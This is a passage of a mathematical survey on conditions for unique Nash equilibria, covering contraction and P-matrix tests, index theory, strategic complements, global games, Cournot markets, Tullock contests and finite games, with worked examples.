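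When players only encourage each other, every off-diagonal entry of J is zero or negative. Scutari and colleagues point out that such a matrix is a P-matrix exactly when it passes the spectral-radius test. So for linear games of this kind, the contraction test is also exact, and the P condition adds nothing. The P condition has an advantage when some players discourage others.

### Three players in a ring, and four

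Suppose n players sit in a ring and each is discouraged only by the player before them. Player i receives

uᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − 3xᵢxᵢ₋₁,

so the best response is max(0, 1 − 3xᵢ₋₁). This belongs to the class of linear network games that Parise and Ozdaglar study. With three players, J is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| F₂ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| F₃ | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The determinant of J is 1 + 27 = 28. Leaving out any player breaks the ring, so the smaller principal minors all equal 1, and J is a P-matrix. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses 1/4.

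The sign test gives the same answer without determinants. If a change z fails it, every player with zᵢ ≠ 0 has a predecessor who moves in the opposite direction. The signs would then alternate around the whole cycle, which is impossible with three players.

Neither of the earlier methods detects this. The slopes are −3, so differences between profiles triple as they pass round the ring. Best-response iteration from (0, 0, 0) alternates between that profile and (1, 1, 1) forever, and from (1, 0, 0) it returns to its starting point after six rounds.

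Rosen's test fails for all weights. The ring is symmetric, so if some weights worked, the same weights moved one place round the ring would work too. The average over all three positions, which weights every player equally, would then also work. But with equal weights, the change z = (1, −1, 0) makes Σᵢ zᵢ(Jz)ᵢ equal to −1.

With four players, the determinant is 1 − 81 = −80, and the alternating change (1, −1, 1, −1) fails the sign test. The game now has three equilibria: 1/4 for everyone, (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). When one player does more, the next does less and the one after that does more. In a ring of four, this chain encourages the first player to do still more, while in a ring of three it discourages the first player's increase.

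If the strength of the effect is k instead of 3, the three tests succeed in the following ranges.

| Players | Contraction test | Rosen's test | J is a P-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | k < 1 | k < 2 | every k |
| 4 | k < 1 | k < 1 | k < 1 |
| 5 | k < 1 | k < 1.24 | every k |

### Counting equilibria by sign

The conditions so far must hold at every profile, whereas index theory requires information only at the equilibria. The *index* of a regular equilibrium is the sign (+1 or −1) of the determinant of J after removing the rows and columns of players who are at a limit of their range. If every player is at a limit, the index is +1.

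Suppose each player chooses from a closed, bounded interval, payoffs are smooth and concave in the player's own choice, and every equilibrium is regular. Then there are finitely many equilibria and their indices sum to +1. If the determinant must be positive at every equilibrium, each index is +1, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

For two players, a graph shows why. As in the first section, the combined response takes player 1's choice through player 2's best response and back through player 1's. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it crosses from above to below one more time than from below to above. The determinant has the same sign as 1 minus the slope of the combined response, so it is positive where the graph crosses from above to below.

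In the linear game with d = 2, the slope is 4 at the crossing for (1/3, 1/3) and 0 at the crossings for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The determinants from the earlier regularity check are −3, 1 and 1 respectively, so the indices are −1, +1 and +1, which sum to +1 as required. In the ring of four, the equal profile also has index −1 and each alternating profile has index +1.

The index condition is also necessary in games whose equilibria are all regular, because the indices sum to +1 and a lone equilibrium must therefore have index +1. A game can still have a unique equilibrium that fails the condition if the determinant there is zero. For example, a single player with payoff −x⁴ has one best choice, x = 0, where the second derivative is zero.

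Cachon and Netessine call this method the most general of those they survey and also the hardest to apply, because the modeller must know the sign of a determinant at equilibria that may have no formula. The equilibrium conditions themselves often help. Take the square-root game with unequal returns, in which player i receives

rᵢxᵢ√xⱼ − xᵢ²/2,

with r₁ and r₂ positive. The best responses are r₁√x₂ and r₂√x₁, with slopes r₁/(2√x₂) and r₂/(2√x₁). Near zero these slopes grow without limit, so J is not a P-matrix everywhere. But at a positive equilibrium r₁ = x₁/√x₂ and r₂ = x₂/√x₁, which turns the slopes into x₁/(2x₂) and x₂/(2x₁). Their product is 1/4, and the determinant is 3/4, whatever the returns.

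It remains to show that the sum over positive equilibria equals +1, which requires excluding (0, 0). To do this, we restrict choices to between a small ε and a large M. If ε is below both r₁² and r₂², and M is above both, every best response lies strictly between ε and M. The restriction then creates no equilibria, and for small enough ε and large enough M it removes no positive one. So the game has exactly one positive equilibrium.

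The count can also be used to check claims of a unique "non-degenerate" equilibrium. A regular zero-effort equilibrium has index +1, so the indices of the other equilibria must sum to zero, and if those equilibria are all regular, there must be an even number of them. For example, the square-root game with an extra cost of 0.1 has two positive equilibria besides (0, 0), one near 0.013 with index −1 and one near 0.787 with index +1. If best responses are bounded, a modeller who reports a regular zero-effort equilibrium and exactly one other has either missed an equilibrium or found one that is not regular. In the original square-root game, (0, 0) is not regular, which is why (1, 1) can be the only other equilibrium.

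If a search finds only regular equilibria and their indices do not sum to +1, it has missed at least one equilibrium. A sum of +1 is some evidence that the search found them all, but not proof, because it may have missed equilibria whose indices cancel.

### The index condition in Cournot markets

In 1987, Charles Kolstad and Lars Mathiesen used index theory to prove that a Cournot market, where firms compete in output, has exactly one equilibrium if and only if the determinant for the firms that produce is positive at every equilibrium. They assumed that industry output is bounded, that the equilibria are regular, and that each firm's profit is pseudo-concave in its own output, which makes any point where marginal profit is zero a maximum.

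The determinant reduces to a sum with one term per firm. Let p(Q) be the price at total output Q, and let Cᵢ(qᵢ) be firm i's cost. A unit from a rival shifts firm i's marginal profit by p′ + qᵢp″, and a unit from firm i shifts it by this amount plus p′ − Cᵢ″. If Cᵢ″ − p′ is positive for every firm, the determinant is positive exactly when

Σᵢ (p′ + qᵢp″)/(Cᵢ″ − p′) < 1,

where the sum runs over the firms that produce. The condition holds easily if rivals' output always discourages each firm, because every term is then negative.

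The condition can also hold when some firms respond to rivals by producing more. Suppose p = 1/(Q + b), where b > 0 is a fixed supply from outside the industry, and unit costs are constant. A firm that produces more than half of the total supply Q + b raises its output when a rival expands, so its term is positive. But with m firms producing, the sum is 2Q/(Q + b) − m, which is below 1 for any outputs and any m ≥ 1.

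### Stability implies uniqueness, but not the reverse

Index theory links the number of equilibria to how players behave near them. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, expresses the index condition in terms of best-response slopes for games in which every equilibrium lies inside the players' ranges. An equilibrium has index +1 exactly when the product of the factors 1 − λₘ is positive, where λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the signed matrix of slopes. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor, so only real eigenvalues above 1 can make the product negative.

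An equilibrium is locally stable under best-response iteration if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. It is locally stable under gradual adjustment, in which all players move towards their best responses at the same speed, if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Either condition rules out real eigenvalues above 1. Hefti concludes that a game has exactly one equilibrium if every equilibrium is stable under at least one of the standard adjustment processes, even if the process differs between equilibria.

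The theorem also implies that a game with several equilibria has at least one that is unstable under all of these processes. Simulated players who adjust from random starting points will almost never settle at that equilibrium. Convergence in every run therefore doesn't establish the theorem's hypothesis, which also covers any equilibria that no run finds.

Uniqueness does not imply stability. In the ring of three, the eigenvalues of the slope matrix are −3 and 1.5 ± 2.6i. The product of one minus each eigenvalue is 28, which is positive, so the index is +1. But the complex pair has real part 1.5, which is above 1, so players who start near 1/4 and adjust gradually at equal speeds spiral away from the game's only equilibrium. Stability also depends on the players' relative speeds, which do not affect the index. If one player adjusts twelve times as fast as the other two, the equilibrium becomes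 locally stable.

Hefti identifies games in which the two properties do coincide, including those where each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the total of all players' choices, provided that best responses are not decreasing at equilibrium.

### Which condition implies which

Each derivative test implies the next, and examples from this section and the previous one show that none of the implications can be reversed.

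| Test | Where it must hold | A game that passes it but fails the test above |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction (spectral radius of the absolute slopes) | every profile | |
| Rosen's derivative test, with one set of weights | every profile | four identical Cournot firms |
| J is a P-matrix | every profile | the ring of three |
| Positive determinant for the players not at a limit | equilibria only | the square-root game, among positive choices |

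The contraction test implies Rosen's condition because suitable weights exist whenever the spectral radius is below 1. Rosen's condition implies that J is a P-matrix because the weights only rescale its rows by positive factors, which doesn't change the signs of its principal minors. If J is a P-matrix at every profile, then every regular equilibrium has index +1.

Published comparisons can seem to contradict this order because some papers apply the P condition to a different matrix. Parise and Ozdaglar, following earlier work by Scutari and others, use a matrix of worst cases. Its diagonal entries are each player's smallest curvature, and its other entries are minus the largest absolute cross effects. Scutari and colleagues note that this matrix is a P-matrix exactly when the spectral-radius test succeeds, so this version of the P condition is equivalent to the contraction test.

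Parise and Ozdaglar show that this condition and strong monotonicity do not imply each other:

- Ten players all discourage one another with strength 0.5. F is strongly monotone with α = 0.5. The worst-case matrix ignores the difference between encouragement and discouragement, and its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5, so it is not a P-matrix.
- One player discourages five others with strength 0.9, and nobody influences that player. No row has cross effects that sum to more than 0.9, so the worst-case matrix is a P-matrix. F is not monotone, because the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is 1 − 0.45√5, or about −0.006.

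J itself is a P-matrix in both games. The second game fails the unweighted version of Rosen's test but passes when the influential player has a slightly larger weight than the others, such as 1.02.

Two of the sources overlook this distinction. Jin, Vorobeychik and Liu (2021), in *Multi-Scale Games*, state that the worst-case condition makes F strongly monotone. Cachon and Netessine state that diagonal dominance makes the matrix of second derivatives negative definite, which would also make F strongly monotone. The game with one influential player is a counterexample to both statements. Diagonal dominance is enough if it holds for columns as well as rows. The equilibrium is still unique without this, and best-response iteration converges to it, but results that use the constant α need not hold without weights. One such result is the bound δ/α on how far errors in simulated marginal payoffs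 can move an equilibrium.

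## Games that reduce to an ordering or a single number

The tests so far measure how strongly players affect one another. Two kinds of game have a structure that allows a different proof of uniqueness. If each player's best response rises when the others' actions rise, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and the equilibrium is unique exactly when the two are the same. If each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through a total, finding the equilibria only requires solving one equation in one unknown.

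### Best responses that rise together

A game has *strategic complements* if each player's best response rises or stays the same when the others do more. With smooth payoffs, it is enough that ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is never negative, which makes every off-diagonal entry of J zero or negative. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) finds this structure in models of price competition, arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology.

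Suppose every choice lies between a floor and a ceiling, and best responses are continuous. If best-response iteration starts with everyone at the ceiling, the first round can only lower choices. Lower choices produce lower best responses, so no later round raises any choice, and the iteration converges to an equilibrium. This is the largest equilibrium, because every equilibrium lies at or below the ceiling, and each round of best responses preserves that ordering and leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so the iteration never falls below it. Iteration from the floor rises to the smallest equilibrium in the same way.

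Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that games of this kind have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. The result relies on Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which requires neither continuous best responses nor concave payoffs. But Amir and De Castro (2013) note in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses* that such existence results do not address uniqueness.

The game has exactly one equilibrium if and only if the two runs meet. An example is the square-root game with a subsidy of 0.1, where the best response is √xⱼ + 0.1 and choices are capped at 4.

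| Round | Run from the floor | Run from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Both runs converge to 1.19, so (1.19, 1.19) is the only equilibrium. Stopping after five rounds still guarantees that every equilibrium has both choices between 1.08 and 1.22. Without the subsidy, the run from the ceiling goes to (1, 1), but the run from the floor stays at (0, 0), the zero-effort equilibrium that runs from positive starting points miss.

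If the players are interchangeable, the largest and smallest equilibria are symmetric. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) point out in *Strategic complementarity in games* that such a game has a unique equilibrium exactly when it has a unique symmetric one. A modeller then only needs to solve x = B(x, …, x), where B is any one player's best response.

Milgrom and Roberts proved that the two extreme equilibria bound all strategies that survive repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and therefore all mixed and correlated equilibria. A wide class of learning processes also ends up within these bounds. So if a game with strategic complements has only one pure equilibrium, it has no other mixed or correlated equilibrium, and players who learn in these ways converge to it. In the ring of three, where players discourage one another, uniqueness did not guarantee convergence.

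Some games with discouraging effects also qualify once we reverse the scale on which we measure some players' choices. In the linear game with d > 0, player 1's best response falls as x₂ rises, so it rises as −x₂ rises. The two runs then start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). With d = 1/2 both converge to (2/3, 2/3), and with d = 2 neither moves, because both starting points are equilibria. Reversing every second player also works in a ring of four, but in a ring of three any reversal leaves at least one discouraging link. Vives and Vravosinos add that most games have strategic complements under some ordering, if the modeller may choose it after finding the equilibria. The property is therefore of little use without further structure.

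### Showing that the largest and smallest coincide

A proof on paper must show that the largest and smallest equilibria coincide for all parameter values. In price competition models, it often helps to look at the firm whose price differs most between two supposed equilibria.

Under *logit* demand, customers choose firm i with probability sᵢ, proportional to exp(vᵢ − pᵢ), where vᵢ is the quality of its product and pᵢ its price. Firm i earns (pᵢ − cᵢ)sᵢ, where cᵢ is its unit cost, and its profit is highest when its margin pᵢ − cᵢ equals 1/(1 − sᵢ). Now suppose there are two equilibria.

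1. Pick the firm whose price differs most between them, and call the difference δ. Call the equilibrium in which this firm charges more the dear one, and the other the cheap one.
2. Raise every price in the cheap equilibrium by δ. All market shares stay the same.
3. Lower the rivals' prices to their levels in the dear equilibrium. The firm's share falls or stays the same.
4. The firm's share in the dear equilibrium is therefore no larger than in the cheap one, so neither is its best margin. But its price is higher by δ, which is a contradiction.

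Milgrom and Roberts prove that price competition with linear, logit or constant-elasticity demand has a unique equilibrium. Replacing profits with their logarithms changes no best response and gives these games strategic complements, so the result also excludes any other mixed or correlated equilibrium.

Another route uses the shape of the best responses. With a single variable, an increasing concave curve that starts above the diagonal crosses it only once, because after the crossing it has to stay below. Ceparano and Quartieri (2015) prove a version for any number of players in *Nash equilibrium uniqueness in nice games with isotone best replies*. Each player picks a number from a closed, bounded interval and has a payoff with a single peak. The game has exactly one equilibrium if every best response

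- does not fall when others do more,
- is above the floor even when everyone else is at the floor, and
- is *chain-concave*, meaning concave along every line on which no player's choice falls while another's rises.

Chain-concavity is weaker than concavity. For choices between 0 and 1, the function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is chain-concave but not concave, because it curves upwards when x₁ rises and x₂ falls.

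The proof compares the smallest equilibrium y with the largest, z. Suppose they differ.

1. Extend the line from z through y a little further, to a point x below y. This is possible because every choice in y is above the floor.
2. By Tarski's theorem, y is the smallest profile at which no player wants to do more. Since x is smaller, some player's best response to x is above that player's choice in x.
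3. At z, the same player's best response equals their choice. Since y lies between x and z, chain-concavity puts the player's best response to y above their choice in y.
4. But y is an equilibrium, so the two are equal, which is a contradiction.

The theorem covers the earlier game with best responses min(10, 1 + 2xⱼ), on which the slope tests failed. These best responses are increasing and concave, and they equal 1 at zero, so the equilibrium is unique. The best responses must be positive at zero. If they are 2xⱼ − 1, kept between 0 and 10, the game has equilibria at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (10, 10). The cap is also essential, since the original game has no equilibrium without it. For unbounded choices, Ceparano and Quartieri add the condition that at some profile every player would rather choose a lower value.

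They also restate the conditions in terms of marginal payoffs, for games whose best responses have no formula. Each player's marginal payoff must be positive when everyone chooses the minimum, must not fall as others increase their choices, and must be quasi-concave in all the choices jointly. In their example, two players choose between 0 and 1, with marginal payoffs 4 + 4xⱼ − 24xᵢ². Moving from (0, 0) to (1/12, 1/12) raises both marginal payoffs from 4 to about 4.17, so Rosen's condition and the P-matrix condition both fail. They fail at choices that are never best responses. The theorem still applies, and the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). Here the best responses can be solved for as √((1 + xⱼ)/6), and contraction would also prove uniqueness because their slopes never exceed 0.21.

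A similar argument works for games with a zero-effort equilibrium. Suppose best responses are increasing, and multiplying all choices by a factor t between 0 and 1 reduces each best response by a smaller proportion, as when the best response is √xⱼ. If there are two different positive equilibria, call them y and z so that at least one player chooses more in z than in y. Let t be the largest number for which tz is at or below y for every player, which must be below 1. Each player's choice in y is then at least their best response to tz, which is strictly more than t times their choice in z. So t could have been larger, which is a contradiction. The game therefore has at most one positive equilibrium, even if zero is also an equilibrium.

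### Private information that removes equilibria

Players with strategic complements often face a coordination problem, which has several equilibria if everyone knows the payoffs. Suppose two players each decide whether to invest. Investing yields t if the other player also invests and t − 1 if not, and staying out yields 0. If both players know t and it lies strictly between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are strict equilibria.

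Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that slight private uncertainty about t can remove one of them, and called such games *global games*. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied the idea to currency attacks. In a simple version, t is drawn uniformly from a wide range, and each player sees a signal equal to t plus a private error drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. A player who sees s then expects t to be s on average, and thinks the other's signal is as likely to be above s as below it.

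1. A player with a signal below 0 stays out, because investing loses money on average even if the other invests.
2. Suppose both players know that anyone with a signal below some cutoff k stays out. A player whose signal is exactly k gives at least even odds to the other staying out, so investing pays at most k − 1/2. If k is below 1/2, this player stays out, as does anyone with a signal slightly higher, so the cutoff rises.
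3. Repeating the argument moves the cutoff from 0 to 0.11, 0.19, 0.25, 0.29 and on towards 1/2.
4. The same reasoning from the other side shows that players invest if their signals are above 1, then above 0.89, 0.81, 0.75 and so on, down towards 1/2.

The only strategy that survives is to invest when the signal is above 1/2 and stay out when it is below, with a tie at exactly 1/2. As before, one run starts from the floor and the other from the ceiling, but these runs are over strategies instead of numbers, and this time they meet. The threshold stays at 1/2 however small the errors are. When t is 0.4 and the errors are small, both players stay out, although each would earn 0.4 if both invested.

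Uniqueness comes from private errors in the players' reports about t, which leave each player unsure what the other has seen. If both players see the same report, each knows the other's estimate, and both equilibria return whenever that estimate is between 0 and 1, however inaccurate the report is.

Many real settings supply common information of this kind. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) studies players who receive private signals about one another's actions. These signals carry information about t, which should help to select one equilibrium, but they also help players coordinate. The coordination effect is stronger, and sufficiently precise signals guarantee multiple equilibria. The paper also cites work by Andrew Atkeson, and by George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning, on financial markets, where prices make private information public and can restore multiple equilibria.

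A visible first mover can have a similar effect. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), followers learn from a leader's action, and behaviour is generally not unique, although the paper identifies conditions under which it is. When players share information through noisy channels, the usual cutoff strategy may not be an equilibrium. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows this and, under conditions on the noise, uses Banach's theorem to construct a more general threshold equilibrium.

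*A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) lets players hold different beliefs before they receive any signal. The equilibrium is unique if their public disagreement is substantial, while dispersion in private signals creates multiple equilibria, the reverse of the standard result.

A global game is therefore a different model, and proving uniqueness in it does not prove uniqueness in the original game, which still has two strict equilibria. The global game's prediction is only as reliable as the evidence that players are uncertain in the way it assumes.

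### Games in which only the total matters

In an *aggregative game*, each player i's payoff depends only on their own choice xᵢ and on the total Q of everyone's choices. Player i's marginal payoff is then a function mᵢ(xᵢ, Q). *Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited* (von Mouche and Quartieri) shows that the game has at most one equilibrium if every mᵢ strictly falls as xᵢ rises with Q held fixed, and does not rise as Q rises with xᵢ held fixed.

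The proof takes three lines. Suppose a and b are different equilibria and the total in b is at least as large as in a. Then some player chooses more in b. With a higher choice and a total that is no lower, that player's marginal payoff is strictly lower in b than in a. But the player could have chosen more in a, so the marginal payoff there is at most zero, and could have chosen less in b, so the marginal payoff there is at least zero. The marginal payoff in b is therefore at least as high as in a, which is a contradiction.

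Suppose n players each have the linear game's payoff, and each discourages all the others with strength d. Player i's marginal payoff is

a − xᵢ − d(Q − xᵢ) = a − (1 − d)xᵢ − dQ.

For 0 ≤ d < 1, it meets both conditions, so the equilibrium is unique for any number of players. At d = 1, the player's own choice drops out and the condition determines only Q, which is why the two-player game had a line segment of equilibria.

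The same structure turns the search for equilibria into a single equation. Suppose each player's best response falls when the rivals' total rises, but by less than one unit per unit. For each Q there is then at most one choice xᵢ(Q) that is a best response when the overall total is Q, and it falls as Q rises. An equilibrium is a solution of

x₁(Q) + ⋯ + xₙ(Q) = Q.

The left side decreases in Q and the right side increases, so there is at most one solution. Vives and Vravosinos state the condition as a slope above −1. Von Mouche and Quartieri trace the technique to independent work by Reinhard Selten and Ferenc Szidarovszky in 1970. Unlike the contraction test, this condition does not become stricter as the number of players grows.

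### Uniqueness in Cournot markets

Cournot competition is the standard aggregative game. With price p(Q) and costs cᵢ(qᵢ), firm i's marginal profit is p(Q) + qᵢp′(Q) − cᵢ′(qᵢ). Von Mouche and Quartieri compare five uniqueness results for such markets, none of which limits the number of firms:

- Luis Corchón's result requires p′ < cᵢ″, so that marginal cost never falls as fast as price does, and p′ + qᵢp″ ≤ 0, so that a rival's extra output never raises a firm's marginal revenue. These are the two conditions of the three-line proof.
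- Frederic Murphy, Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster (1982) assume that industry revenue Qp(Q) is concave and that costs are convex, and that either revenue or every firm's cost is strictly so.
- Xavier Vives assumes that the logarithm of price is concave up to the output at which price reaches zero, that costs rise with output, and that p′ < cᵢ″.
- Gérard Gaudet and Stephen Salant (1991) use the index condition of Kolstad and Mathiesen, but with a more elementary proof that does not have to exclude degenerate equilibria.
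- Szidarovszky and Koji Okuguchi (1997) take the price to be a constant divided by Q, with at least two firms and strictly convex costs.

The price function 1/(1 + Q) gives concave revenue but has a convex logarithm, so it satisfies the second result's assumption about demand but not the third's. The price function e^(−Q) satisfies the third result's assumption but not the second's. The market with price 1/(1 + Q) resembles the earlier one that passed the index condition although some firms produce more when their rivals do. For example, if two firms each have a unit cost of 1/100, a firm's best output is 16 when its rival produces 3, and 21 when its rival produces 8.

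Several of these results show only that there is at most one equilibrium. Proving that one exists takes a further argument, for example that very large outputs always lose money. A price that stops at zero creates a kink in payoffs, which theorems for smooth demand do not cover. Von Mouche and Quartieri prove that if each firm's cost rises with output and is lowest only at zero output, replacing negative prices with zero leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. A modeller can therefore prove uniqueness for the smooth version that allows negative prices, and the result also holds when the price stops at zero.

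### The Tullock contest

When the price is V/Q, a firm's revenue is Vqᵢ/Q, which is also a contestant's expected winnings when a prize of V goes to each player with a probability equal to their share of total effort. This is the *Tullock contest*, after the economist Gordon Tullock, and a standard model of lobbying, research races and conflict. Player i chooses effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives

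Vxᵢ/Q − cᵢxᵢ.

A player's best response first rises and then falls as the rivals' total grows, so the contest has neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes. The slope of the best response is also unlimited when the rivals do very little, so the contraction test fails. *Share functions* avoid both problems. With sᵢ = xᵢ/Q, player i's marginal payoff is V(1 − sᵢ)/Q − cᵢ. Setting this to zero, and allowing for players who stay out, gives

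sᵢ(Q) = max(0, 1 − cᵢQ/V).

Each share is close to 1 when Q is tiny, falls as Q grows and reaches zero at Q = V/cᵢ. With two or more players, the sum of the shares is therefore above 1 for small Q and falls strictly until it reaches zero. It equals 1 at exactly one Q, which determines every share and every effort. The formula does not apply at Q = 0, but that cannot be an equilibrium, because any player could win the whole prize with a tiny effort.

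When V = 1 and the costs are 1, 1 and 3, only the first two players are active. Their shares sum to 1, so 2(1 − Q) = 1 and Q = 0.5. The third player's share is max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0, so this player stays out. The first two each choose 0.25 and get a payoff of 0.25. If all three were active, the shares would sum to 3 − 5Q = 1, so Q would be 0.4 and the third share would be −0.2, which is impossible. The third player enters only if their cost is below 2. At a cost of 1.5, for example, Q is 4/7 and the shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

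The argument extends to convex costs. Player i's condition becomes V(1 − s)/Q = cᵢ′(sQ). Raising either s or Q lowers the left side but not the right, so s must still fall as Q rises. Szidarovszky and Okuguchi studied this setting. Altman and colleagues compared bids across two equilibria to reach the same conclusion for players who value their shares differently.

The shares need not behave this way when effort has increasing returns. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) studies contests in which player i's effort x counts as aᵢx^r, where r is the *elasticity* of effort and may differ between players. When r is at most 1, the cost of producing aᵢx^r is convex, so the share argument applies with aᵢx^r as the player's choice. The argument fails when r exceeds 1 because the cost is then concave. Suppose three identical players have r = 1.8, a cost of 1 per unit of effort and a prize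 of 1. If two of them each choose an effort of 0.45, each receives 0.05, and the third would lose money at any positive effort. Any two of the three can be the active pair, so there are at least three equilibria.

### When a contest has no single total

Some contests give players more ways to affect one another than a total can capture. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who invest in AI for cybersecurity. The probability of a breach has the Tullock form

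q = q₀h(a) / (q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)sd)),

where a and d are the attacker's and defender's investments, s measures the defender's information and q₀ is the breach probability when neither invests. Attacking investment works in two ways. It raises the strength of the attack h, and it lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. The attacker gains B from a breach and pays c_a per unit, and the defender loses V and pays c_d per unit.

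Bono shows that if √(h/δ) is strictly concave, the game has at most one *interior* equilibrium, one in which both sides invest. The condition holds, for example, if h is concave and δ falls in proportion to 1/(1 + βa).

The proposition does not show that an interior equilibrium exists. As Bono acknowledges, it also doesn't cover equilibria in which one side invests nothing, and the model allows a fixed cost of adopting AI that can make staying out attractive. A separate proposition shows that gradual adjustment converges from any starting point, but it assumes that the equilibrium is unique among all equilibria, not just among interior ones.

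The proof also has a gap. It inserts the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff and then maximises over a. An attacker who moved first and anticipated the reply would solve that problem, but in a Nash equilibrium the attacker takes d as given. Let q(a) be the breach probability when the defender replies optimally to a. The proof solves q′(a) = c_a/B, whereas the Nash condition is

2(1 − q)q′ − (c_d/(Vs))(1/δ)′ = c_a/B.

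The conclusion still holds because, under Bono's assumptions, the left side of the Nash condition also falls as a rises. Where 1/δ is convex, neither term rises and the first strictly falls. Where 1/δ is concave, the second term rises, but differentiating q² shows that the first falls by more than the second rises. The condition therefore has at most one solution.

Reward-sharing among Bitcoin miners raises a similar difficulty. Groups of miners, called pools, can send some of their computing power into rival pools to collect a share of the rewards without contributing. A pool's payoff depends on how much power it sends to and receives from each rival, as well as on the total, so the number of relevant quantities grows with the number of pools. Wang and Chen (2021) proved in *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* that the game with two pools has exactly one equilibrium in which neither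 pool randomises, which settled an earlier conjecture. Based on experiments with three pools, they conjecture that the equilibrium is unique for any number of pools.

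## Finite games and mixed strategies

In a *finite game*, each player has a finite list of options, such as entering a market or staying out. The only equilibrium may require players to randomise, so a uniqueness claim has to cover mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to the options, as well as pure strategies, which pick a single option. Most of the conditions so far rely on payoffs that curve in the player's own choice. They rarely help here, because the expected payoff from a mixed strategy is linear in the player's own probabilities.

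### Payoffs without curvature

Suppose two players each have two options, A and B. Player 1 plays A with probability x and player 2 plays A with probability y. Player 1's expected payoff is x times the payoff from A plus (1 − x) times the payoff from B, and neither payoff depends on x. Player 1 therefore plays A for certain if A does better against y, and B for certain if B does better. Randomising is a best response only if the two payoffs are equal.

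In *matching pennies*, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the coordination game below, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise.

| | Matching pennies | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gain from A over B | 4y − 2 | 3y − 1 |
| Player 2's gain from A over B | 2 − 4x | 3x − 1 |
| Equilibria (x, y) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1), (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) |
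| Determinant of J | 16 | −9 |

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because one player always wants to switch. If only one player randomised, the other's fixed choice would give the randomising player a strict preference. So in equilibrium both players must randomise and be indifferent, which happens only when each plays heads with probability 1/2. The coordination game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players are indifferent because each chooses the first action with probability 1/3. Each gets an expected payoff of 2/3, less than in either of the other equilibria.

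A player's gain from playing A instead of B does not depend on that player's own probability of playing A, so the diagonal of the game matrix J is zero. Three of the earlier tests therefore fail. Rosen's condition requires a positive weighted sum, but the sum is zero when only one player's mixture changes. J cannot be a P-matrix because its diagonal entries are principal minors, which would have to be positive. Best responses cannot form a contraction because they jump between 0 and 1.

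The index still distinguishes the two games. The determinants give (1/2, 1/2) index +1 in matching pennies and (1/3, 1/3) index −1 in the coordination game, where the other two equilibria have index +1.

In two-player zero-sum games, F is monotone in the weak sense, so the equilibria form a convex set. A regular equilibrium is isolated, and a convex set with an isolated point contains no other points, so any regular equilibrium of such a game is its only equilibrium. For matching pennies, the non-zero determinant at (1/2, 1/2) is therefore enough to prove uniqueness.

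### Eliminating options

Iterated deletion of dominated choices also works in finite games, where a mixed strategy may dominate a choice. In the following game, player 1 picks the row and receives the first number in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

An equal mixture of Top and Bottom earns 1.5 against either column, while Middle earns 1, so the mixture dominates Middle even though neither Top nor Bottom does so alone. Once Middle is eliminated, Left dominates Right for player 2. Against Left, player 1 prefers Top, so (Top, Left) is the only equilibrium.

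The argument covers mixed strategies and also games in which a mediator recommends strategies to the players. A player told to play Middle would do better with Top or Bottom, whatever the recommendation revealed about the other player. Viossat (2009) points out in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* that a game in which repeated deletion leaves one profile therefore has a unique correlated equilibrium.

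### Equilibria that use every option

Deletion removes no options in games like rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is *completely mixed*, meaning that every player gives every option a positive probability. For two players, linear algebra can find such equilibria. Player 2's probabilities must make player 1 indifferent between all of player 1's options, and vice versa. If each player has n options, this gives n + 1 linear equations for player 2's n probabilities and player 1's payoff, which have exactly one solution if their determinant is non-zero. *On Some Saddle Point Matrices and Applications to Completely Mixed Equilibrium*, by Milchtaich and Ostrowski, gives necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind for a game to have exactly one completely mixed equilibrium.

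According to *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* (2024), Weinstein proved in 2020 that a two-player game has a completely mixed equilibrium if and only if neither player has two mixed strategies of which one weakly dominates the other (it never does worse and sometimes does better). The condition is necessary because the dominating strategy would earn strictly more against an opponent who uses every option, so the player could not be indifferent between the two.

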